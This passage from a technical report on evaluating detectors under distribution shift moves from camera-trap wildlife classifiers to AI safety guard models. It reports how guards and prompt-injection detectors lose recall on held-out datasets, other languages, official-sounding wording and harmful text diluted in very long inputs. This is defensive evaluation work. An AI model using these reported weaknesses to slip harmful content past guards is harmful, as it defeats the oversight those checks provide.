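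At new cameras, performance fell much less for finding animals than for identifying them. Mean average precision for finding animals, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 100% for a perfect detector, fell from about 77% at familiar cameras to about 71% at new ones, so the shortfall from perfect grew by about 30%. With the most confident frame from each sequence, the shortfall grew by only about 5%. This supports the usual two-stage design, which finds animals first and then identifies them.

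The average hid the detectors' very low precision at high recall. At 95% recall, precision was 1%, or 99 false boxes for every correct one. A safety team that needs high recall should ask for the false-positive rate at that recall on the new sites, rather than rely on a score averaged over thresholds it would never use.

### Habitats, countries and a standard benchmark

Norman, Bischoff and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, went on to test new cameras and new habitats separately, in tropical forest with different levels of human disturbance. They scored models by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

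F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

At new cameras in forest with a level of disturbance included in the training data, the mean F1 was 0.32, the score of a model whose precision and recall are both 32%. In forest with a level of disturbance not included in the training data, the mean F1 was 0.27. Training on several levels of disturbance raised the 0.27 to 0.41, and cropping images to the animals the detector found raised it to 0.73. But cropping also lost the animals the detector failed to find, and these have to count as misses.

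Other researchers have found losses of a similar size. Fergus cites a study of Canadian national parks in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at training locations to 68.7% at new ones. Handling images from new cameras has also become a standard problem in the wider field of machine learning. Inoshita and colleagues report that WILDS, a 2021 benchmark for testing models on unfamiliar data, adopted iWildCam, a collection of images from camera sites around the world, as one of its tests.

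### A region where every model did worst

Base models have improved much since 2018, but accuracy can still drop sharply at new sites. Inoshita and colleagues collected night-time wildlife images from three regions of Japan, Mie, Shizuoka and Wakayama. They trained on two regions and tested on the third, repeating this for each region. With a small classifier trained on top of an existing image model, accuracy on five common species was 83.9% in Mie and 81.6% in Shizuoka but only 59.3% in Wakayama.

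The Mie data were photographs and the rest were video, so the type of camera might have caused the gap in accuracy. A further test used only the two video regions, training on one and testing on the other. Accuracy was 83.6% in Shizuoka and 53.1% in Wakayama, so the difference between photographs and video could not account for the gap.

They then changed the base model. BioCLIP is trained on images of living things, DINOv2 on unlabelled general images, and the third model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

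| Base model | Mie | Shizuoka | Wakayama |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, unchanged, with a small classifier on top | 83.9% | 81.6% | 59.3% |
| BioCLIP, with further training | 86.1% | 93.4% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet model, with further training | 88.4% | 95.7% | 72.5% |
| DINOv2, unchanged, with a small classifier on top | 97.5% | 95.5% | 80.3% |

Wakayama came last every time, 16 to 27 percentage points below the average of the other two regions. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the data and that better models cannot overcome it, but their own table supports a milder conclusion. Replacing BioCLIP with DINOv2 cut Wakayama's error rate from about 41% to 20%, which would matter a lot to anyone working there. It cut errors in the other regions even more, so Wakayama still lagged behind them.

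They also tried training methods designed to help models work in unfamiliar places. One of these, GroupDRO, gives extra weight to whichever group of training data the model performs worst on. Measured by F1 averaged over species, it narrowed the gap between Wakayama and the other regions from 0.143 to 0.085. Most of the narrowing came from a fall in Mie's score from 0.536 to 0.430, while Wakayama's barely changed, from 0.371 to 0.375. Reporting only the gap would have made this look like a success, which is another reason to report the score for every site.

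The result also depends on how much data the test holds out. When Inoshita and colleagues held out one camera position within Wakayama and trained the ImageNet model on the others, its accuracy at the five larger positions ranged from 78% to 93%. When they held out the whole region, its accuracy was 72.5%. A company about to launch a detector in a new country would learn little from holding out one customer in a country it already serves.

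Only two regions were available for training in each test, and the regions had different mixes of species. The study shows that a model can fail badly in one new region while doing well in another, but three regions are too few to say how often that happens.

### Models that held up

DeepFaune-SSA, the main model in Fergus's African study, did much better. It uses MegaDetector to find the animal, then identifies it with a classifier for 33 kinds of sub-Saharan animal. It named the species correctly in 90.1% of images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, three countries that had supplied no training data. Accuracy was similar in Namibian desert (91.3%), Malawian woodland (89.7%) and Kenyan savanna (89.4%). It failed to find the animal in 1.6% of images, so most of its errors were in naming.

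The study compared it with SpeciesNet, Google's global model, which identified the species correctly in only 53.0% of images. SpeciesNet detected 97.7% of the animals, and when it gave a species name, the name was right 93.6% of the time. But it gave one for only 57% of images, compared with 83% in its developers' own test. For most of the others it gave a broader label, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo. Those labels were often correct, but they would not set off an alarm for a particular species. SpeciesNet's precision stayed high in the new places while its recall fell sharply, so a team that checked only the species names it gave would not have noticed the drop.

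These figures have limits. Fergus developed DeepFaune-SSA, capped the number of pictures of each species, and ran SpeciesNet at its default settings. All the sampled images had an animal label, so the figures don't measure false alarms on empty frames. An average over a whole country can also hide cameras where the model does badly.

Researchers at Oregon State University trained a model to recognise only bighorn sheep, using images with a deliberate range of local backgrounds. *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (Lundeberg, 2025), the university's account of the work, reports almost 90% accuracy from 10,000 training images. The model was about as accurate at new sites in the region as at the training sites, provided that the training images had varied enough backgrounds. Recognising one species in one region is easier than telling 33 kinds of animal apart in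 three countries.

### What separates the good results from the bad

Varied training data probably helps most at new sites. The DeepFaune-SSA images came from several African projects over seven years, whereas the models tested in Wakayama had trained on images from one or two other regions. Norman and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that training on several levels of forest disturbance improved results on a level the model had not seen.

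More images from the same places seem to help less. In the British study, Fergus trained the classifier on a random tenth of the animal crops, about 4,270, and it was about as accurate on outside images as a model trained on all 42,719. A random tenth still includes images from many of the cameras, so it keeps most of the variety. The classifier also started from a strong base model, which may be why it needed fewer examples than the thousands per species that Beery and colleagues had estimated.

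Good evidence also supports the two-stage design. In the African study, two single-stage detectors trained on the same regional images as DeepFaune-SSA identified the species correctly only 55% to 56% of the time. Fergus attributes the two-stage system's higher accuracy to its architecture. However, that system also used MegaDetector, which other people had trained on millions of images from many projects, so the extra data may explain part of the difference.

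These factors would not have singled out Wakayama in advance. Shizuoka also supplied video, mostly of deer, but the same models did far better there. An evaluator can use the factors to decide which sites look risky, but still has to test the sites themselves.

### Guard models on unfamiliar datasets

Researchers outside the companies seldom have access to real traffic, so when they test safety classifiers, they usually hold out public datasets instead of products or customers. Each dataset has its own format and style, which can act like the background in a camera's images.

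*When Benchmarks Lie* shows how strong that background is in 18 datasets of ordinary text, harmful requests and attacks on chatbots. A simple classifier correctly identified an item's dataset 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only malicious items and five contained only harmless ones, so a detector could often get the right answer just by recognising the source, as with the deer and badger cameras.

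The study trained a probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. It scored the probe by AUC, the chance that a random malicious item gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 with random splits but 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the chance of ranking such a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Recall on the six entirely malicious datasets varied far more than the AUC suggests.

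| Dataset held out | Content | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in the output of software tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Attacks hidden in emails | 71.4% |
| yanismiraoui | Prompt injections | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% |

The probe missed 9% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 57% of those in HarmBench. Its false-positive rate also varied, from 0.4% on a set of everyday instructions to 17.4% on business emails. Detection also depended on the base model. A probe on a small Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, while the Llama probe in the table caught nearly all of them.

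Seven standard remedies changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. One of them, which removed the information that best identified the dataset, raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. As with GroupDRO in Japan, the average revealed little about the changes at each site.

Guard models built from whole language models lose accuracy on new datasets too. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained three versions of one guard, each on a different dataset, and tested every version on all three datasets. They report F1 for unsafe prompts, not recall, and it is given here as a percentage.

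| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Scores are best compared down each column, because some test sets are harder than others. In each column, the guard trained on the same dataset scored highest, by 6 to 15 points. A user who saw only guards' scores on their own datasets would expect an F1 of 84 to 89 but might get 70 on a different one.

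Released products can show much larger differences. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless items. One detector caught 95.1% of attacks on a benchmark whose material was in its training data and 2.1% on another benchmark. Both figures are somewhat generous because Liu set a separate threshold for each benchmark, using the test items themselves. Liu also found that training on an attack's wording only as a short prompt did not help a detector find the same attack inside a software tool's output. Removing exact copies of training items from a test is therefore not enough to show how a detector will handle a new format.

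The size of the loss varies between guard models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that accuracy was 57.2 points lower on new prompts than on public ones for one guard model and 6.5 points lower for another. Using a written policy instead of training examples does not solve the problem. *CourtGuard* (2026), which takes that approach, reports a recall of 0.59 on ToxicChat.

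A detector's score can also collapse on new data because the new test has a different target. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one released detector scored a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and zero on an unseen one, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But the detector was built to find prompt injection, and the second benchmark tested for harmful requests. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that the same detector caught no harmful requests in its data either, so the zero may show only that the detector wasn't built to find them. A site test has to keep the definition of the target the same and change only where the cases come from.

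### Holding out products and customers

A company can run a more realistic test than these by holding out part of its own traffic, as Google did when it trained probes on one product and tested them on another. The company first has to decide what will be new to the detector when it is in use. If the detector is about to cover a new language, the company should hold out all traffic in one language. If it sells the detector to other businesses, it should hold out all traffic from some customers. Even a familiar product's traffic changes over time, so a test on last year's traffic doesn't measure how well the detector will work on new traffic.

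The next step is to group related examples. All the conversations from one account belong in the same group, even if the person used several products, and so do copies and rewordings of one prompt. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) keeps every paraphrase and disguised version of an example in the same split. *Gate AI* (2026) runs one test that groups near-duplicate prompts and an ordinary random one, and the difference in scores shows how much the copies inflate the result.

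Copies are harder to handle in chat than in photographs because people share prompts that work, and the same prompt may appear in many products within days. Deleting all the copies would make the test harder than real traffic, where every catch of a well-known attack counts toward the detector's recall. But if they stay in, it would be hard to tell how well the detector catches new attacks. The company can report recall separately for known and new prompts.

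The company should test the detector at the threshold it will use in practice. *Gate AI* chooses a single threshold, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and applies it to all 16 of its datasets. If a detector needs a different threshold for each product to perform well, the company needs labelled data from every new product before it can rely on the detector there.

Datasets may also follow different rules about what is harmful. *CorrectGuard* (2026), a system for predicting when a guard model is wrong, holds out each of 13 public datasets in turn and converts each dataset's own labels into yes or no. If one dataset counts insults as harmful and another does not, a detector trained on the second will seem to miss cases in the first, although it is applying the rule it learned. Such disagreements may cause part of the drop in performance in any test across datasets. Before counting misses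 at a new site, the evaluator should have the same reviewers relabel a sample from every site under one written policy.

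## Testing at night and on other poor-quality inputs

A test on held-out sites can still overstate how well a detector works if most of the pictures were taken in daylight. Camera traps take infrared pictures at night, and these have no colour. The camera also needs a longer exposure, which blurs moving animals, and the flash fades with distance, so distant animals look dark.

The mix of animals also changes at night. Foxes and badgers may replace deer, and some species appear only after dark. In the Japanese dataset that Inoshita and colleagues collected, about 76% of the image crops are infrared, and the Japanese hare has no daytime crops. A lower score at night could therefore come from worse pictures, animals that are harder to recognize, or both.

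### Separating the darkness from the animals

Suppose a detector gets these results on 1,000 animals by day and 1,000 at night.

| | Animals by day | Recall by day | Animals at night | Recall at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 900 | 95% | 300 | 90% |
| Foxes | 100 | 70% | 700 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 92.5% | 1,000 | 69% |

Recall falls by 23.5 percentage points. To see how much of the fall comes from the change of species, apply the daytime recall to the night-time animals:

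0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%

Having more foxes lowers recall by 15 points, from 92.5% to 77.5%. Lower recall within each species accounts for the other 8.5 points. A team that saw only the bottom row might buy better flashes, even though most of the problem is the detector's poor recall on foxes at any hour.

Inoshita and colleagues tested only sika deer, which removes the effect of the species mix. A model trained on daytime colour pictures recognised 63% of the deer in night-time infrared pictures, and one trained on infrared pictures recognised 75% of the deer in colour pictures.

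These figures don't show exactly how much darkness lowers performance, because there is no matching score for a model trained and tested by day. The infrared model may also have had more training pictures. Most working models are trained on both kinds of picture, so the result is mainly evidence against using a detector in conditions missing from its training data. The labels are also less certain at night. The two experts' agreement (*κ*) was 0.645 on infrared crops and 0.720 on the others, so some apparent errors at night may be errors in the labels.

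### Volunteers and software in Doñana

Santoro and colleagues compared day and night images for several species. Experts labelled 51,588 images from 35 cameras in Doñana National Park in south-western Spain, and the researchers tested three other sets of labels against the experts' labels. EfficientNet, a model the team trained mostly on local images, classified whole pictures. DeepFaune, a public model for European animals, found and cropped the animal first. The third set came from volunteers on the citizen-science website Zooniverse, who saw one picture at a time, whereas the experts could look at the whole sequence when unsure.

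| | Recall at night | Precision at night |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Fell | No significant change |
| EfficientNet | No significant change | Fell |
| DeepFaune | No significant change (*p* = 0.08) | Fell |

The study reports these changes in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is recall or precision. The volunteers' recall fell by 1.20, which would lower a daytime recall of 90% to about 73%. Each model's precision fell by about 1.0, which would lower a daytime precision of 90% to about 77%.

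The steady recall of the two models is only weak reassurance, because the comparison leaves out the animals whose detection depends most on night-time performance. Rabbits, hares and badgers appeared too rarely by day to compare their daytime and night-time scores. Foxes appeared often enough at both times, and recall for them did fall at night across the three methods.

The project's rules may have made the volunteers' losses worse. Three "empty" votes were enough to retire an image as empty, but a species name required five matching votes. If each volunteer independently overlooks the animal 10% of the time and otherwise names it correctly, about 3% of animal pictures would get three "empty" votes before five correct ones. If volunteers overlook 30% of animals in dark pictures, the figure rises to 35% for those pictures. A safety team that closes a case after a few reviewers dismiss it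 could lose hard cases in the same way.

### How an "empty" label becomes a miss

The two models' precision fell at night mainly because more of the images they labeled "empty" had something in them. A biologist may still look at a picture of a fox that the software has labeled a badger, but usually nobody looks at one it has labeled "empty".

Santoro and colleagues interpret the lower precision of the "empty" label at night as a sign that the models may be missing nocturnal animals. That is plausible, but precision also falls when fewer of the images are truly empty. Suppose there are 1,000 animal pictures by day and 1,000 at night, and the software labels 5% of each set "empty". With 9,000 truly empty pictures by day, the label is right 99.4% of the time. With only 1,000 at night, it is right 95.2% of the time, although the software missed 50 animal pictures in each case. Recall for each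 species shows whether the models are missing nocturnal animals, because it doesn't depend on the number of empty pictures.

Likewise, 99.9998% of the conversations that the imaginary chatbot detector left unflagged were harmless, although it missed 20% of the harmful ones.

The experts also labeled some pictures empty that weren't. In the recheck described earlier, they corrected 370 labels, which is under 1% of the collection but almost three times the number of badger images (129). That recheck relied on MegaDetector to find the doubtful pictures, and DeepFaune's detector was trained on MegaDetector's boxes. DeepFaune may therefore miss some of the same animals that the labels omit, which would make its measured recall too high.

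These errors caused errors in the estimates of where animals live. The table gives the median estimated probability, across the park, that a species used a site.

| | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Badgers | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Rabbits and hares | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

The models made rabbits and hares look two to three times as widespread as the experts' labels did. Only 439 of the images showed a rabbit or hare. If a model wrongly labelled 1% of the others as rabbits or hares, it would add 511 false records, more than the number of real ones. One false record is enough to mark a site as occupied that day, but a later picture can make up for a missed animal. The models made badgers look less widespread than the experts' labels did, so no single correction would fix both errors.

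### A small test at Chernobyl

In *The successes and pitfalls*, Maile, Duggan and Mousseau (2023) ran a model on pictures from 12 cameras in the Chernobyl Exclusion Zone. It succeeded in 27 of 46 daytime events (58.7%) and 31 of 68 low-light events (45.6%).

The difference of 13 points is in the expected direction, but with so few events, a simple 95% interval runs from about −5 to +32 points. The researchers scored an event as a success only if the model got both the species and the number of animals right. A herd of five red deer counted as four was a failure, so these figures are not miss rates.

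The difference was larger for rain and snow, with the model succeeding in 34% of events with either and 56% of events with neither. But precipitation was correlated with the time of day, so the two differences may partly measure the same thing. A regression on weather and image contrast found no significant effect of either. Maile and colleagues left day and night out of the regression because they overlapped so much with contrast. They suggest that varied training pictures had made the model robust to the weather, but 114 events are too few to rule out an effect that the study failed to detect.

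### Languages with little training data

Some text is also harder for a safety classifier to judge. It may be in a language that was rare in the training data, or the harmful part may be two lines in a very long document. Such text may differ in content too, just as different animals appear at night. For example, people who write in Swahili may ask for different things from people who write in English.

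In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) ran the equivalent of the sika deer test on guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take, such as sending a payment, against what the user asked for. They translated the user's requests into five languages but kept the agent's actions and the labels the same. To measure how much the guards' verdicts vary without translation, they also reworded the English requests and changed their spacing.

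The table gives the change in recall, in percentage points, on 352 unsafe actions.

| Guard | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −3.1 | −4.5 | −4.3 | −3.7 | −7.4 |
| Safiron 8B | −0.6 | −1.4 | −3.4 | −2.8 | −3.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 0.0 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Some medium-sized guards instead blocked more safe actions. Nemotron 3.5, for example, wrongly blocked 5 percentage points more of them when the request was in Amharic. Gemini's row is all zeros because its verdicts stayed the same even when the researchers removed the request altogether.

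A small average change can hide large changes in individual cases. One guard blocked 12% of the actions that followed a particular English request, but 92% of those that followed its Turkish translation. Another guard, ShieldAgent, changed about 12% of its verdicts in Swahili, but its recall moved by only 0.6 points because the changes largely cancelled out.

These losses may be smaller than those in ordinary chat, because the dangerous action stayed in its original form. But many of the changed verdicts were in cases where the agent's English reasoning repeated the request, so the guards may have reacted to the mismatch between languages, which a conversation entirely in Amharic would not have.

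Wording can matter far more than these differences between languages. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated requests directly in 13 language settings, then rewrote the harmful ones to sound like professional or official enquiries. They also tested harmful answers. The figures below show recall for all the languages combined.

| Guard | Plain requests | Official-sounding requests | Answers |
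|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 44% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 5% |

If the Turkish cases in a test are more formal than the English ones, the effect of tone will look like an effect of language. The low figures also partly reflect different definitions. Zhao and colleagues took their rules from regional regulations and gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each item, while the other three guards applied their own general categories.

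Training on the target languages can nearly close the gap with English. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.891 for user requests in English and an average of 0.879 in ten Indian languages, after training on all eleven. F1 can stay the same when recall falls if precision rises, so a team would still need to know the recall in each language.

### Very long inputs

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful texts inside neutral Wikipedia passages of increasing length. Across 15 guard configurations, recall fell by an average of 50 points as the passages grew from about 250 to about 32,000 words.

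| Guard | 250 words | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |

As the passage grows, the input gets longer and the harmful part becomes a smaller share of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues also filled the space with copies of the harmful text. Recall then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% in neutral text, so most of the loss came from dilution. Some of WildGuard's errors had another cause. At the greatest length, the researchers counted about 40% of its outputs as errors because they were not in a readable format. A live system needs a rule for such outputs, because treating them as "safe" turns them into misses.

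Kramár and colleagues found the same weakness in probes for cyberattack requests, using prompts padded with computer code and up to about a million tokens long.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
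| Probe the team selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, using only its highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Simple arithmetic explains the first row. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +10, and every other token scores −1. The average score of a 200-token prompt is then +4.5, well above a threshold of zero. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is −0.999, almost the same as without the request.

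An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but that alone was not enough. The selected probe calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so distant harmless text cannot dilute the score. However, taking a maximum gives longer prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm. The probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

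The selected probe missed fewer long attacks than short ones, but the long attacks came from a different set of requests, which may have been easier. Using the same requests in both tests would have separated the effect of length from the effect of the requests.

### Speech and scans

Speech recognition can replace the one word that makes a message harmful, and software that reads a poor scan can drop a line. The detector then receives clean-looking text with the evidence missing. A test on typed messages can't show this loss because it happens earlier, when the speech or scan is converted to text.

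A team can measure how much recall drops on poor-quality inputs by testing the detector on clean and degraded versions of the same cases. It could take 200 typed harmful messages, have people read them aloud over ordinary phone lines, and run the detector on both the typed text and the transcripts. If the detector catches 180 typed messages and 150 transcripts, its recall is 15 points lower on the transcripts. Reviewers should label each case from the original recording or page. If they label from the damaged text, they may mark harmful cases as harmless, and those cases won't be counted as misses.

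### A table of conditions and classes

The results belong in a table with a row for each condition and a column for each class of harm. The conditions should be ones the system records for all traffic, such as language, length and input type, so that the team knows how common each one is. Each cell should give the number of cases as well as the recall. The figures here are invented.

| Condition | Fraud | Self-harm | Weapons | Harmless items flagged |
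|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 276 of 300 (92%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 0.1% |
| English, very long | 42 of 60 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | No cases | 0.4% |
| Swahili, short | 32 of 40 (80%) | 3 of 4 | No cases | 0.3% |

If every row uses the same threshold, reading down a column shows how the condition affects one class, as in the sika deer test. To get an overall figure, the team should weight each cell by how common the team expects its cases to be in use, because the test set may contain far more short English cases than the traffic does.

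An empty cell can mean that the harm doesn't occur in that condition or that nobody has found it there. The Japanese hare has no daytime pictures because it is nocturnal. A lack of weapons cases in Swahili may only mean that no Swahili speaker has looked for them.

The best way to fill such a cell is to find real cases. If the team can't find any, it can translate known cases or place them in long documents, and mark the results as artificial. Fluent speakers should check translations. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), a study of when chatbots refuse harmful requests, traced some of its most extreme results to severe mistranslations. It also found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data, so a team can't assume that an untested language is weaker.

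The neighbouring cells can provide a rough estimate. In the table, very long inputs cut the odds of a catch to about a fifth for both fraud and self-harm. The same cut for weapons would lower the odds from 9 to 1 to 1.8 to 1, or a recall of about 64%. This assumes that length affects all harms alike, which may not hold. In Doñana, darkness lowered recall for foxes but not significantly for deer or boar. The estimate is therefore useful for deciding what to test next, but it should not go into the table as a measured result.

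If a cell stays empty, the report should mark it "not measured" and show how much the gap could change overall recall. Suppose recall is 88% in the measured cells, and the team expects 10% of harmful conversations to fall in the unmeasured ones. Overall recall could then be anywhere from 79%, if the detector misses all of those conversations, to 89%, if it catches them all.

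## Testing on rare species and rare harms

Some cells in a table of conditions and classes stay almost empty however long a team collects data, because a few classes make up most of the data and many others hardly appear. Statisticians call this a long tail. In the Japanese dataset that Inoshita and colleagues collected, sika deer and raccoon dogs account for about 70% of the 12,642 image crops. It also has 465 crops of hares, 95 of badgers and 5 of cats. A chatbot company will probably also have far more examples of insults than of requests for help with a poison.

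### How a rare animal turns into a common one

A classifier has to combine how well a picture fits each species with how common each species is. For a blurred animal that could be a deer or a hare, the calculation is

odds of deer to hare = (fit to deer / fit to hare) × (number of deer / number of hares)

The Japanese dataset has about 12 deer for every hare. If a picture fits both species equally well, the odds are 12 to 1 that it shows a deer, a probability of about 92%. If it fits a hare four times as well, a deer is still the better guess, at about 75%. If it fits a deer three times as well, the probability of a deer is about 97%.

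A neural network doesn't apply this formula explicitly, but ordinary training pushes its probabilities towards the same result. This makes its answers more accurate for most pictures, but it also means the network labels most unclear pictures of rare species as common animals that look similar. Having few examples makes this worse, because a model trained on 20 pictures of hares may not have learned to tell a hare from a small deer in poor light.

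When a safety classifier mistakes a rare harm for something more common, the effect depends on the classifier's labels. A guard model that names categories of harm may put the rare harm into a more common harmful category, and someone may still review the conversation. A detector that only separates harmful from harmless has no other harmful category to use. A request for help with a poison may resemble thousands of innocent questions about medicines, and a detector that scores them alike will miss the harmful request.

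### Confident mistakes

Many teams plan to have people check only the items the model is unsure about, but this misses any mistakes the model makes with high confidence. When Inoshita and colleagues tested a model on Wakayama, the region it had not trained on, it labelled some hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs as sika deer with a confidence of about 0.97 to 0.99.

The researchers show these mistakes as examples and don't report how often they occur. Rarity can't fully explain them, because raccoon dogs were the main species in Mie, one of the two training regions, so the model had plenty of examples. The unfamiliar region probably contributed too.

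They ranked the labels by confidence and measured accuracy on the more confident half, which nobody would review. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of all errors that fall in that half.

| Region tested | Accuracy on all crops | Accuracy on the confident half | Errors in the confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mie | 83.9% | 98.7% | 4% |
| Shizuoka | 81.6% | 98.6% | 4% |
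| Wakayama | 59.3% | 81.5% | 23% |

Inoshita and colleagues recommend sending the uncertain half of the labels to experts, which would remove about three quarters of the errors in Wakayama. But almost one in five of the unchecked labels would still be wrong, and a rare species could be missing from them entirely.

Adjusting the confidence scores with temperature scaling did not solve the problem. This method divides a model's raw scores by a single number to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. It reduced the average gap between the two from 4.7 to 2.1 percentage points in Mie and from 6.9 to 3.1 in Shizuoka, but increased it from 8.8 to 14.7 in Wakayama.

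High confidence was more reliable in familiar places. While building the dataset, the team trained a model partly on 1,000 labelled crops from the same videos and had it suggest labels for the rest. Experts changed only 1.15% of the suggestions with a confidence of at least 0.9, but they confirmed those suggestions in bulk and may have missed some errors.

A harm detector's "uncertain" items are usually those that score just below the threshold. Reviewing them will find harmful conversations that the detector nearly flagged. But if the threshold is 0.5 and a rare harm typically scores 0.02, reviewing conversations that score between 0.4 and 0.5 will usually miss it.

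### Species that are not on the list

The hare was rare, but it was one of the five species the model in this test could label. The model had no label for cats, so it would have given any cat one of those five labels. Adding more pictures of cats to the test would show that the model fails on them, but setting a threshold for "cat" labels or reviewing more of them couldn't help, because the model would never produce any.

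Open-set detection is meant to recognise such animals as unfamiliar. Inoshita and colleagues trained models on the five most common species, then mixed new pictures of those species with pictures of rarer animals, such as badgers and red foxes. Each method gave every picture a novelty score. The researchers evaluated the scores using AUROC (the AUC used earlier), which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar animal gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one.

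The simplest method, which treats low confidence as a sign of novelty, had an AUROC of 0.825. Two other methods reached 0.934 and 0.955. The better one runs the model several times with random parts switched off and measures how spread out the resulting probabilities are.

Low confidence was a much poorer guide to unfamiliar animals in Wakayama, the region where the model made the most mistakes, than in Mie or Shizuoka. With the simplest method, AUROC was 0.964 in Mie, 0.844 in Shizuoka and 0.663 in Wakayama (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). Inoshita and colleagues give no regional results for the two stronger methods, so the fair comparison for 0.663 is the simplest method's overall score of 0.825, not the 0.955 from a stronger method.

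New kinds of harm also appear, such as a drug that nobody had heard of when the company wrote its policy. Novelty scores are less useful here than for wildlife, because most unfamiliar conversations are harmless. An evaluator can still test how a detector handles a missing category by leaving one known category out of training and counting how many of its cases the detector flags. A detector that catches 60% of extortion cases without having trained on any has learned something that carries over between harms, but if it catches only 5%, the company should expect it to miss most cases of the next new harm too.

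### How many examples a species needs

*Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* (Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) gave biologists an early answer to how many labelled pictures are enough. This study of Canadian national parks, mentioned earlier, used 47,279 images. At familiar locations, the best model's recall depended heavily on the number of training images.

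| Training images for the class | Classes | Mean recall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 41 | 75.0% | 32.9 points |
| 500 to 999 | 6 | 87.4% | 10.3 points |
| 1,000 or more | 8 | 97.1% | 1.4 points |

Schneider and colleagues suggested about 1,000 images per species as a rough guide. That number was optimistic at the time, because they split bursts of five pictures at random between training and test sets, so the test included near copies of training images. It is now mainly of historical interest, since newer base models can learn from far fewer examples, as Fergus's British classifier did.

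The spread in the first row is more informative than the mean. The model's overall accuracy was 95.6%, but its recall was zero on woodrats, muskrats, small birds and runners. Those four classes had only six test images between them, and 37 of the 41 classes in that row had fewer than ten each, so many of the perfect scores are as unreliable as the zeros. The number of training images did not determine recall on its own. The model found every cougar after training on 635 images, but only 75% of red foxes after training on 688.

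### Right totals, wrong species

In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026) tested whether such errors change what ecologists conclude. They trained classifiers on images from Kenya and Nepal, deliberately mislabelling between 1% and 50% of the training data. To make the errors realistic, they swapped the labels of species that people often confuse on iNaturalist, a website where volunteers share and identify wildlife photographs. They also tried training on much less data.

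The number of species recorded at each camera stayed close to the experts' count even when up to 10% of the labels were wrong or half of the training images were removed. One correct label is enough to put a species on a camera's list, as in the fox example earlier.

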